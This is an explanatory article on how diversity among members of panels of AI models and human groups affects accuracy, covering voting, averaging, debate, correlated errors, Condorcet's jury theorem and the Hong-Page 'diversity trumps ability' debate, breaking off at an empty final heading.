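# Diversity and premature convergence in panels of AI models and in group judgement

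## What a panel of models is, and what diversity and convergence mean

A panel of models is a group of AI models that answer the same question. The members are usually large language models, programs that generate text in reply to a written request (a prompt), though people can sit on a panel too. Developers use panels to catch errors, because one model may be right where another is wrong. Panels of human judges are much older, and much of what researchers know about panels comes from statistics, social psychology and the philosophy of science. Researchers in all of these fields have had to work out when differences between members improve the final judgement and when members have agreed too soon.

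Suppose a tenant wants to leave a flat on 30 June and asks three models for the last day to post the notice. All three receive the lease, which requires two months' notice. Two answer 30 April. The third answers 25 April and cites a clause near the end of the lease, under which a letter counts as received five days after posting. The third answer is right, and posting on 30 April would cost the tenant another month's rent.

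### Three things to do with the answers

One design merges the answers into one, which is called aggregation, and a panel that does this by a fixed rule is an ensemble. A majority vote returns 30 April. Averaging the dates gives 28 April, which no model proposed and which is also too late. A rule that selects one member's answer might return either of the proposed dates. In fusion, a model writes a new answer from the members' answers, and it will keep the clause if it gives the clause more weight than the two-to-one count. Merging spares the tenant any further work, but a plain vote discards the reasons along with the losing answer, so the tenant sees a single date and can't tell that one model gave a different one.

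A second design is debate, in which the models read one another's answers and may revise their own. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a typical procedure in which three different models first answer alone, then go through two revision rounds, each time receiving the others' responses from the previous round. Unlike a vote, debate shows the clause to the two models that missed it, but it also shows the majority's date to the model that was right. The revised answers are no longer independent, so three models that agree after reading one another do not supply three separate pieces of evidence. According to *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), facts and viewpoints can also drop out of the discussion as models converge, and a score for the final answer does not measure that loss.

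The tenant could also ask to see all the answers side by side. This keeps both dates and the clause, and the tenant can check them against the lease. But the tenant then has to aggregate the answers, and may simply pick the most common one, as a vote would. Experiments are needed to find out how well people choose in this position.

### Bias and random error

Asking one model three times would be cheaper than asking a panel of different models. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can bring different answers. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how much the answers vary. Repeating the question helps with some kinds of error but not others.

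Suppose the tenant asks one model five times what the move will cost. The true figure is £1,000, and the model answers £1,050, £1,150, £1,200, £1,250 and £1,350. The average answer is £1,200, which is £200 too high. That £200 is the model's bias, an error it repeats whenever anyone asks. The scatter around £1,200 is random error, or noise, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is £100. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman said in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Here that is 40,000 + 10,000 = 50,000, which matches the average of the five squared errors.

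If those five answers are typical of the model, averaging n independent requests gives an expected squared error of 40,000 + 10,000/n. Five requests give 42,000 and a hundred give 40,100. More requests cannot bring the error below 40,000, because the bias term does not contain n. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate bias with a team at a shooting arcade whose shots all land in one area away from the bull's-eye, where the next shot can be expected to land too.

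Votes behave in the same way, except that adding votes makes the result worse when most samples give the same wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer is 25 April, and a model gives it in 40 percent of samples and 30 April in the other 60. A single sample is wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority of three samples about 65 percent, and a majority of 101 samples about 98 percent. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes how voting over one model's samples reduces variance when the model is mostly right and strengthens confidence in the error when it is not.

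The complication is that being wrong most of the time need not sink a vote, provided the wrong answers scatter. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, put this into one quantity, the truth margin:

Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

Here p is the share of right answers and κ is the share of wrong answers that match the most popular wrong answer. In the lease example, all the wrong answers give the same date, so κ = 1 and Δ = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If they were spread evenly over three dates, κ would be one third and Δ would be +0.2. As independent votes are added, the panel settles on the right answer if the margin Δ is positive and on the most popular wrong answer if it is negative. Sampling the same model again changes neither p nor κ, so it cannot turn a negative margin into a positive one.

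Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per problem from each of several models and computed the probability that two wrong answers from the same model to the same problem were identical. For two sizes of the Qwen3 model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, the probability was 61 to 77 percent, compared with 33 percent if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. On the competition problems of AIME, where the answer is a number rather than one of a few options, it was 10 to 26 percent. Having Qwen3 write out its reasoning before answering raised the probability in all ten comparisons, though it also made errors rarer.

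Longer reasoning doesn't reliably remove an error from the first attempt either. Shen and Yao asked Qwen3-8B for an immediate answer, then repeated the question with full step-by-step reasoning. On MuSR, a set of puzzles in story form, 62 percent of the answers that were wrong at first came back as the same wrong answer. On the exam questions of MMLU-Pro the share was 26 percent, so reasoning changed most of the wrong answers there. Qwen3-8B is small by the standards of late 2026, and the percentages may well differ for the strongest models, but averaging answers doesn't remove a bias they share, whatever the size of the model.

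### Four kinds of diversity, and why different answers are not enough

Here, diversity means the degree to which panel members give different answers. At least four arrangements go by that name, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

The members of a panel can be different models, built by different companies or trained on different data. This arrangement has the best chance of changing the bias, although different models share many of their errors. The members can also be several samples from one model, which differ only by random error.

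Panel members can also differ in their prompts or roles. A developer can reword the question, or tell one copy of the model to answer as a housing lawyer and another as a landlord. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, treat rewording as an alternative to using different models. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an assigned persona as a "sampling cue" that steers the model towards a less usual part of what it has learned but does not give it a person's abilities. The housing-lawyer prompt might make the answer more likely to include the posting clause, but it does not add any legal knowledge that the model lacked.

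Finally, members can hold different evidence. *Optimal collective decision making* describes a company considering an investment abroad, where one manager knows the country's law, another its education system and a third the local market. If the landlord had changed the posting rule in a later letter, a model with the letter could contribute information that no model could get by rereading the lease.

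None of these guarantees that models make different errors, which is what improves accuracy. The model in the earlier example gives cost estimates centred on £1,200 when the truth is £1,000. A second model centred on £900 and another centred on £1,500 both differ from it by £300. Averaging with the £900 model gives £1,050, a large improvement. Averaging with the £1,500 model gives £1,350, which is worse than asking the first model alone. Shen and Yao likewise conclude that a mixed panel helps in voting by having fewer errors in common, and that variety by itself does nothing.

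Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, distinguishes two easily confused measures for pairs of models answering questions with a right answer. Disagreement is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right. Co-failure is the share on which both are wrong. The pair's average error rate always equals the co-failure rate plus half the disagreement rate.

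Two models that each get 70 of 100 questions right and fail together on 10 will split on 40, with exactly one of them right. This fits the identity, since their average error rate (0.30) equals their co-failure rate (0.10) plus half their disagreement rate (0.20). Someone who could always tell which model was right would score 90. This ceiling is called the oracle accuracy and equals 1 − β, where β is the share of questions on which every member fails. Disagreement, co-failure and the ceiling are all the same for a model that gets 90 right paired with one that gets 50 right and fails wherever the better one fails. But here the better model reaches 90 alone, and the weaker one adds nothing. A high rate of disagreement can therefore mean that the members complement each other, or only that one of them is bad. Two models may also give different wrong answers to the same question, in which case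 the panel looks diverse but contains no right answer.

### When convergence is premature

A panel converges when its members' answers become more alike over time. The term "premature convergence" is common in evolutionary search, where a program keeps a population of candidate solutions and makes new ones by altering and combining them. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) uses it for a population whose members become near-copies of one another before the program has properly explored the possibilities. Researchers who study groups describe the same failure among people. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) argues that many ways of improving teams work by preserving different solutions for longer before the team settles on one.

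For a panel, convergence is premature when the members agree before they have examined the available information or alternatives, and a better answer is lost as a result. If the two mistaken models read the posting clause and change to 25 April, the panel has converged in one round, but not prematurely. If the third model gives up 25 April because the other two answered 30 April, and no model has dealt with the clause, the convergence is premature. That change of answer is conformity, a response to the others' answers rather than their reasons. If all three models had missed the clause from the start, the fault would be a shared error rather than convergence, because their answers would not have differed to begin with.

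Most panels are supposed to converge eventually, since the tenant needs one date. Smaldino and colleagues therefore want diversity to be transient. They note that prolonging it can lead to a better solution but takes longer, which may not be worthwhile when time is short. In *Communication speeds up but impairs the consensus decision*, pairs of people had to agree on an estimate of a colour. They settled faster when they could communicate, but their estimates were less precise.

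Speed alone is still a poor test of premature convergence. *MADIAVE* (2025), a study of models that debate product attributes, such as the shape of a pendant, found that the models frequently reached consensus after one or two rounds, and it had to sort the outcomes into correct convergence, incorrect convergence and no convergence. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano put together stock portfolios. At low sampling temperatures, an initial lean towards American shares became a biased consensus, also within one or two rounds. Higher temperatures made the debates more robust to the initial lean, and in further experiments a mix of different agents softened the shift to consensus.

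The number of changed answers is no better a guide. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o and followed up on the questions where the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, a copy changed its answer in 37 percent of cases. In another 960 cases, a copy kept its answer when asked to reconsider but switched to another copy's answer after seeing the others' answers without their reasoning. Of these switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

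An experimenter with an answer key can therefore measure how often a panel agrees and, separately, how often that agreement is correct, as *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* does. The tenant has no answer key, but can check whether anyone answered the argument for 25 April before the panel dropped that date.

### A deployed panel: Perplexity's Model Council

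Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, announced a panel of models for its subscribers on 5 February 2026, according to LeBigData's *Perplexity lance Model Council* (2026). The user picks three models and types one question. Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models* reports that each model responds independently, and a synthesiser then compiles a table of where the answers agree, where they diverge and which points only one model raised. The user can also open each full answer. The technology site CIOL gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 as example members, and described the synthesiser as a separate model that resolves conflicts where possible and writes a single answer.

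Model Council combines fusion with display and leaves out debate. A tenant who reads only the single answer depends on how the synthesiser resolved the conflict over the date. If the tenant also reads the table, they have a good chance of seeing the clause, listed there as a point that only one model raised.

Perplexity's launch post on X, which LeBigData reproduced, promised "a more accurate, higher‑confidence answer". The company suggested using the product for investment research, complex decisions, creative work and fact-checking. Mint reported no test results supporting the accuracy claim. LeBigData cautioned that a result can look more reliable than it is when several models converge. If all three models answered 30 April, the tenant would see that they agreed but could not tell from the table whether the date was right.

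Microsoft offers a feature of the same name in the Researcher tool of its Copilot assistant, through a preview programme. The feature sends a question to GPT and Claude models at the same time, keeps each full report, and adds a summary of where the reports agree, where they differ and what each one uniquely contributes. The user then chooses one report or combines them.

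## How averaging and voting cancel errors

If one model estimates a tenant's moving costs at £900, another estimates £1,100 and the true figure is £1,000, the average is right. Errors rarely cancel completely, but an exact formula gives how much of the error averaging removes. Votes are harder to analyse because the same disagreement can make the result more or less accurate, depending on which side is right.

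### The ambiguity decomposition

Suppose three models estimate a quantity whose true value is 120, and they answer 90, 100 and 140. The average answer is 110, with a squared error of 10² = 100. The models' squared errors are 900, 400 and 400, which average 566.7. The squared distances of their answers from 110 are 400, 100 and 900, which average 466.7. Subtracting 466.7 from 566.7 gives 100, the squared error of the average answer.

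The subtraction works for any estimates and any true value. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for ensembles of neural networks, and researchers now call it the ambiguity decomposition:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

Spread here means the members' average squared distance from their own average, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity.

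The formula follows from splitting each member's error into two parts, its answer minus the panel's average and that average minus the truth. For the model that answered 90, the error of −30 splits into −20 and −10. The square of a sum is the square of each part plus twice their product. Across the panel, these products add up to zero because the second part is the same for every member and the first parts always sum to zero (here −20 − 10 + 30 = 0). So the average squared error equals the spread plus the squared error of the average, and moving the spread to the other side gives the formula.

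Since the spread is never negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of its members. The formula also works for weighted averages if the weights are positive and sum to one. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the best weight for a member can be zero if the member is very inaccurate or too closely correlated with the rest.

Anyone can calculate the spread without knowing the truth, and it puts a lower limit on the members' average squared error. If the answers are 90, 100 and 140, that error is at least 466.7. A small spread doesn't guarantee a small error, because three models that all answer 90 have no spread and a squared error of 900. Krogh and Vedelsby used the spread to choose training examples for an ensemble of five networks. At each step they picked, from 800 random inputs, the one on which the networks disagreed most. The ensemble learned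 its test function considerably better than one trained on randomly chosen examples.

Researchers who study crowds call the same identity the diversity prediction theorem. In *Leveraging Diversity*, Page writes it as crowd error = average error − diversity, and applies it to a contest to guess the weight of an ox, which the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. The average squared error was 2,956.0 and the diversity, or spread of the guesses, was 2,955.4, so the crowd's squared error was 0.6. A typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, while the average of the guesses was off by less than one pound.

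Page also cites the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for predicting viewers' film ratings at least 10 percent better than Netflix's own system. One team, BellKor, built 107 models. The best model improved on Netflix's system by 6.8 percent, and a combination of the models improved on it by 8.4 percent. The theorem does not guarantee that a combination will beat its best member, as this one did.

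The exact subtraction depends on squaring the errors, but *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that, in expectation, the average answer beats an answer picked at random on any strictly convex measure of error. Roughly, this means that each further step away from the truth adds more to the error than the one before. A deadline doesn't meet this condition, because a letter that arrives a day late harms the tenant as much as one that arrives a week late.

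### Why more spread does not always mean less error

Changing a member's answer generally changes both the spread and the average squared error, so making the members disagree more does not necessarily reduce the panel's error, even though the formula subtracts the spread. The table shows what happens if one of the three models changes its estimate while the truth stays at 120.

| Answers | Average | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
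|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 100, 140 | 110 | 566.7 | 466.7 | 100 |
| 90, 100, 170 | 120 | 1,266.7 | 1,266.7 | 0 |
| 60, 100, 140 | 100 | 1,466.7 | 1,066.7 | 400 |

Both changes more than double the spread. Moving 140 to 170 removes the panel's error entirely, while moving 90 to 60 quadruples it.

Krogh and Vedelsby therefore recommend increasing disagreement only where the members' own errors do not grow. In their own experiment, they trained five networks on 200 examples, holding back a different set from each so that the networks would differ. Holding back 40 examples per network left the ensemble's error unchanged, while in other set-ups the error rose or fell. Each network had less to learn from, and the extra disagreement did not reliably make up for that.

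Real forecasts don't show an advantage for spread either. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined predictions of US economic output that professional forecasters had given the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia since 1968, with about 37 forecasters per survey. When the forecasters disagreed more, their average tended to be further from the truth. The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four. A wide spread can simply be a sign that the question is hard. These correlations are not an argument against averaging, because they were even higher (0.37 to 0.44) when Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated unbiased forecasters, whose averages were about ten times as accurate.

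A wider set of 8,650 forecasts from the same survey is less favourable to averaging. The average beat more than half of the forecasters in 66.8 percent of cases, and beat all of them in only 1.7 percent. Reia and Fontanari conclude that the high reputation of crowds probably comes from attention to their successes. But their count measures how often the average beats individual forecasters, while the decomposition is about the size of the errors. In one survey, 85 percent of the 39 forecasters beat the average because four others were so far off that they pulled it away from the truth. A forecaster picked at random would usually have beaten the average there, but the expected squared error would still have been larger because of the chance of picking one of the four.

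The average of the simulated forecasters without bias beat most of them in 99.8 percent of cases, much more often than the average of the real forecasters did. For 85 percent of the real forecasts, the average was so far from the truth that unbiased, independent forecasters would have been unlikely to produce it.

### Correlated errors and shared bias

Suppose that m members give estimates with the same variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and that every pair of members has the same error correlation ρ. When ρ is 0, the members' random errors are uncorrelated. When it is 1, the members always miss by the same amount in the same direction. The variance of their average is

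σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

The variance of the sum of the m estimates is the total of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of different members. The average is the sum divided by m, so its variance is this total divided by m², which simplifies to the formula. For two estimates, the result is σ²(1 + ρ)/2, as a lecture from Carnegie Mellon University shows.

The table applies the formula to estimates of moving costs with a standard deviation of £100, so that σ² = 10,000.

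| Error correlation ρ | 1 member | 3 members | 10 members | 100 members | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 3,333 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | 4,667 | 2,800 | 2,080 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 6,667 | 5,500 | 5,050 | 5,000 |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 8,667 | 8,200 | 8,020 | 8,000 |

Adding members shrinks only the term containing m, so when ρ is positive the variance never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.5, the variance approaches 5,000 as members are added, which is the variance of just two independent members. However many members there are, a correlation of ρ prevents them from reducing the variance more than 1/ρ independent members would. Three members with a correlation of 0.2 give a lower variance than any number with a correlation of 0.5. Since different language models share many errors, a developer may gain more from finding a less correlated model than from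 adding several similar ones.

A negative correlation would be better still, because one member's overestimate would tend to offset another's underestimate. But the larger the panel, the less negative the correlation can be. The variance of the panel's average cannot be negative, so in a panel of m members ρ cannot be lower than −1/(m − 1), which is −0.5 for three members and about −0.11 for ten.

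All this concerns random error. A bias b that every member shares survives averaging in full, just as one model's bias survives repeated requests. The expected squared error is then

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Page gives the same formula with the covariance in place of ρσ². Ten models that share a bias of £200 and have a correlation of 0.5 have an expected squared error of 40,000 + 5,500 = 45,500. Adding more models could reduce this by at most 500. The spread of the answers doesn't reveal the bias either, because adding £200 to every answer leaves the distances between them unchanged.

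### Condorcet's jury theorem

Panels usually vote on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a letter posted on 30 April arrives in time, because averages make little sense for them. The classic result about votes is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group chooses between two options by majority, and that each voter picks the right one with the same probability p, independently of the others. Adding voters (two at a time, to avoid ties) then raises the majority's accuracy towards 100 percent if p is above one half, and lowers it towards zero if p is below one half.

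If three voters are each independently right 70 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. With five such voters, it is right 83.7 percent of the time. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, as in the earlier lease example, a majority of three is right 35.2 percent of the time.

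The step from three voters to five shows why. The two new voters can change the result only if the first three split two to one and both new voters side with the minority. When each voter is right 70 percent of the time, the new voters correct a wrong majority in 9.3 percent of cases and overturn a right one in 4.0 percent, so the majority's accuracy rises by 5.3 points, from 78.4 to 83.7 percent. When each voter is right 40 percent of the time, the new voters overturn right majorities more often than they correct wrong ones.

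The theorem depends heavily on independence. If three models each answer 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and no two are ever wrong on the same question, the majority is right on all 100. If all three are wrong on the same 30, the majority scores 70, the same as each model. The majority can also do worse than the individual models. If each of the three pairs is wrong together on 15 questions that the remaining model gets right, every model still makes 30 errors, but the majority is wrong on 45 and scores 55.

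Moderate overlap can thus be worse for a vote than complete overlap. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, found the same in simulated votes. Every panel that scored below its best member had members that were positively related but not identical.

Later versions of the theorem allow some dependence between voters if their average covariance becomes small as the group grows. A question that misleads every member breaks this condition, and adding votes then cannot raise the panel's accuracy above its oracle accuracy.

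### Bias, variance and diversity in one equation

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, looked for a single account of diversity that would cover different kinds of prediction. They start from the loss, which is the rule that scores a prediction against the truth, and prove that for many losses

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

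plus a noise term for whatever no model could predict. The expectation is over anything random in how the models come about, such as the choice of training examples. Bias is the loss of a member's typical prediction, so for squared error it is already a squared quantity. Variance measures how far a member strays from its own typical prediction, and diversity is the expected spread around the ensemble's answer.

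For squared error, this is the ambiguity decomposition with the members' average error split into bias and variance. For the five independent requests about moving costs, the expected squared error of 42,000 is 40,000 of squared bias plus 10,000 of variance minus 8,000 of diversity. If the five answers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, diversity would fall to 4,000 and the expected squared error would rise to 46,000.

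The equation is exact for a family of losses called Bregman divergences, provided the answers are combined in the way each loss requires. Squared error needs the ordinary mean. The Poisson loss, which suits counts, needs the geometric mean, and the Itakura-Saito loss, which suits positive quantities, needs the harmonic mean. The family also includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions and covers the cross-entropy loss common in training classifiers. Cross-entropy needs a geometric mean rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

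The choice of mean matters for the equation. If two models assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97 to an event, the rescaled geometric mean is about 0.90, and its cross-entropy loss is 0.085 below the models' average loss whether or not the event happens. The ordinary mean is 0.835, and its loss is 0.013 below the average if the event happens and 0.553 below if it doesn't. Both means guarantee a loss no higher than the models' average, but the gain from the ordinary mean depends on the outcome, so it can't be calculated from the predictions alone.

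Wood and colleagues also show that an ensemble's bias is lower than its members' average bias if the members come from sufficiently different families. If they all come from one family, such as neural networks of a single design that differ only in their random training samples, every member has the same bias, and so does the ensemble.

Even so, a pair can have a larger bias term than one of its members. In the earlier moving-cost example, pairing the £1,200 model with the £900 one cuts the bias term from an average of 25,000 to 2,500. Pairing it with the £1,500 one cuts it from an average of 145,000 to 122,500. The reduction is 22,500 both times, but the second pair's bias term is still larger than the £1,200 model's, which is 40,000.

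In experiments with decision trees (models that predict by applying a series of simple tests), Wood and colleagues found that adding trees to an ensemble left average bias and variance constant, so the whole improvement came from increased diversity. Making the trees deeper changed bias, variance and diversity. They then compared ensembles of small and larger neural networks at recognising handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the ensemble of larger networks was more accurate because its members had lower bias and variance. Wood and colleagues therefore argue against maximising diversity for its own sake.

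### Why diversity measures do not predict a vote's accuracy

The equation fails when answers are scored only as right or wrong. Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question and split three to two. If the three are right, the members' average error rate is 40 percent and the majority vote's is zero, so disagreement removed 40 percentage points of error. If the two are right, the average error rate is 60 percent and the vote's is 100 percent, so the same split added 40 points. Researchers call the first case good diversity and the second bad diversity.

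The effect of diversity on a vote therefore depends on the correct answer, called the label in machine learning. Wood and colleagues prove that this holds for any way of combining answers that are scored as right or wrong, not just majority voting.

Twenty years earlier, Kuncheva and Whitaker had tested whether any of ten diversity measures could predict how well a vote would do. The measures included disagreement, the error correlation ρ and double fault (the co-failure rate of a pair). In one of their examples, the entropy measure, which is highest when votes split as evenly as possible, takes its maximum value both for a panel whose majority is always right and for one whose majority is always wrong. The first panel has two members that are always right and one that is always wrong, and the second has the reverse.

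The first experiment simulated panels of three, five or nine members, in which all members were about equally accurate and all pairs about equally dependent. All ten diversity measures had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.99, in absolute value, with the vote's advantage over the best member. The second experiment covered all 563 possible patterns of votes for three members who each get 18 of 30 items right, which allowed some pairs to be more alike than others. The correlation fell to about 0.5 for nine of the measures and 0.74 for the tenth. In one pattern the members' errors were negatively correlated on average, which ought to be ideal, but the majority got only 17 items right.

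On real data the link was weaker still. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 panels of three simple classifiers (models that sort items into categories) to tell benign from malignant breast tumours. No diversity measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the majority vote's advantage over the best member, and the highest correlation for other ways of combining answers was 0.47. In further tests with nine classifiers on two other data sets, correlations between diversity and accuracy averaged 0.08 to 0.30 in size, and no measure was reliable across the tests. A few correlations were much higher, including 0.95 for double fault in one test, but double fault partly measures accuracy because it counts errors.

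These results are limited because the votes on tumours were rarely much better or worse than the best member, which left little for a measure to predict. Kuncheva and Whitaker also say the link might be stronger for methods that train each new member on the cases earlier members got wrong.

The later experiments by Wood and colleagues help explain the pattern. When they varied only the number of members, diversity accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in how far the ensemble beat its average member. When they kept the number of trees at ten and varied their depth, the share fell to 59 percent, because the trees' own bias and variance were changing too. Panels made of different language models similarly differ in their members' accuracy as well as in their diversity. The dependable way to compare such panels is to score their combined answers on questions with known answers.

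## Whether a diverse group can beat a group of the best

Members of a group can take turns trying to improve a single answer, rather than averaging or voting on finished ones. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled this kind of teamwork and concluded that a team picked at random can outperform a team of the best individuals, which they summarised as "diversity trumps ability". Supporters have cited the result in support of a diversity requirement at the University of California, Los Angeles, and in a brief to the US Supreme Court. Some political theorists also use it to argue that ordinary citizens can decide better than experts, though Landemore and Sakai, in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, call the result more controversial than Condorcet's theorem.

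### A search in relay

The model has 2,000 points in a ring, each standing for a possible solution. Each point has a random value between 0 and 100, which is how good that solution is. Researchers call this arrangement a landscape, with the best solutions as its peaks.

The agents are programs that search for a high value. Each has a rule made of three different numbers from 1 to 12, such as (1, 4, 11). An agent with this rule checks the point one step ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then checks four steps ahead of its current point, then eleven, then one again, and so on. It stops when none of the three checks finds a higher value. Since the order of the numbers matters, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents. An agent's ability is the average of the values it reaches from all 2,000 starting points.

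The agents in a group take turns. Each starts where the previous one stopped, and after the last agent, the first goes again. The group stops only at a point that no member can improve on.

In one run, the best agent scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best agents averaged 87.1 individually and ten random agents 85.6, but as groups the ten best scored 93.2 and the random ten 94.7. Over 50 runs, the groups of the best averaged 92.56 and the random groups 94.53. When Hong and Page allowed steps of up to 20, the gap widened, with averages of 93.52 for the best and 96.08 for the random groups. With groups of twenty and steps of up to 12, the averages were closer, at 93.78 and 94.72, because the twenty best agents were less alike than the ten best. Choosing agents at random lowered individual ability only slightly in this model, since even the worst agent scored only three points below the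 best.

The best agents gain less from teamwork because they use many of the same numbers. On one random landscape, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found that the rules of the nine best agents contained only five numbers between them (2, 4, 5, 6 and 12), and that all nine rules included 4 and 12. That group stops at any point with a higher value than the points 2, 4, 5, 6 and 12 steps ahead. Since the values are random, this is true of one point in six. Nine agents picked at random have on average about 11 of the 12 numbers between them, so they stop only where a point has a higher value than about 11 others, which is true of about one point in twelve. The random group therefore has about half as many places to stop, and those places tend to have higher values.

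### The theorem and a small example

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. With one condition that critics later added (no two solutions have the same value), its main assumptions are:

- All agents value the solutions in the same way, and exactly one solution is the best.
- An agent never moves to a worse solution, and running its rule a second time changes nothing.
- No agent reaches the best solution from every starting point.
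- For every solution short of the best, some agent in the pool can improve on it.
- One agent has a higher average score than any other.

The fourth assumption matters most. It means that a group with every kind of agent can stop only at the best solution.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example that meets all these conditions. It has four solutions, with values rescaled here to 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. The table shows where each of three agents ends up from each starting point.

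| Starting point | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (25) | b | a | b |
| b (50) | b | c | b |
| c (75) | d | c | c |
| d (100) | d | d | d |
| Average score | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

Agent 1 is the best individual, but it stays at b if it starts there, and a second copy would stay there too. Agent 2 can move from b to c, and Agent 1 can then move from c to d. Together they reach d from every starting point and average 100, while two copies of Agent 1 still average 75.

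Pairing Agent 1 with Agent 3 brings no such gain. Agent 3 also stays at b, so the pair averages 75. The two weaker agents together average 81.25, because they can get from a to b and from b to c. Romaniega writes that no group without Agent 1 can outperform it in this example, but this pair has a higher average score than Agent 1.

The theorem compares two groups of equal size. One is drawn at random from a pool of agents, with repeats allowed. The other consists of the best performers from a much larger number of random draws. With probability one, there are group sizes for which the random group does better. A large enough random group includes every kind of agent and always finds the best solution. If the best performers are chosen from enough draws, they are all copies of the single best agent, which together do no better than one of them alone. Hong and Page acknowledge that exact copies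 are an artefact of this simplified version, which has finitely many solutions. In their general version, the best agents are similar rather than identical.

### Is the theorem trivial?

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem merely restates its assumptions. In her illustration, each face of a die represents one of six agents. Fifty throws produce a group that includes all six agents with a probability of about 99.9 percent. In 10,000 throws, the best agent comes up far more than fifty times, so the fifty best performers drawn from these are all copies of that agent. The theorem then compares all six agents with one of them, and its assumptions already guarantee that all six together succeed and that one alone sometimes fails.

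Thompson concluded that the technical language hid how little the theorem proved, and that the theorem was no guide to hiring. An employer can't clone applicants, and ten people painting a house would divide the work, whereas ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall ten times.

Thompson also found that the theorem can fail when two solutions have equal value, because agents can move the group back and forth between them without ever improving. Ruling out ties repairs this, but the result still doesn't explain the simulation, which almost always breaks the theorem's assumption that some agent can improve on any point short of the best. Agents in the simulation move at most 20 points at a time, so they all stop at the second-highest point unless the highest is within the next 20 points. On a ring of 2,000 points, the chance that the highest is that close is about 1 percent.

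Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that Thompson's criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that Thompson did not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. "Incorrect" is too strong for the point about ties, because Grim and colleagues accept that the theorem needs the extra condition, though they note that Page had already added a sufficient one in 2007. Defending the theorem's validity also does not answer the main charge, that it is trivial, since a valid theorem can be trivial. Romaniega supports that charge with a simpler argument. If the best agent fails from some starting point, and a second agent can improve on the result, then the pair must do better than the best agent alone. Proving this requires no probability theory.

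The simulation is harder to dismiss, because its ten best agents are all different and a randomly chosen group still does better. Grim and colleagues reproduced it with groups of nine on 1,000 random landscapes, and the random group did better on 97.6 percent of them.

### Diversity or randomness?

Thompson also reproduced the simulation, but attributed the result to randomness rather than diversity. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm. If diversity were the cause, a maximally diverse group should beat a random one. Thompson built several maximally diverse groups of ten, and all of them scored below the median of 200 random groups. Kuehn, otherwise critical of Thompson, found this discussion of randomness valuable.

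The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the result after all, because groups that are diverse on some measures clearly beat random ones. Hong and Page's measure compares two rules position by position. It counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although agents with these rules have the same stopping points. A group can therefore score highly for diversity while repeating the same few numbers.

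In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of the 2019 paper, Grim, Singer and colleagues instead built groups whose rules repeated as few numbers as possible. These groups beat random ones on every type of landscape in the comparison. So Singer's explanation is the better one within this model. Random selection helps because it usually brings in many different numbers, but deliberate selection can bring in more.

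### When skill carries over

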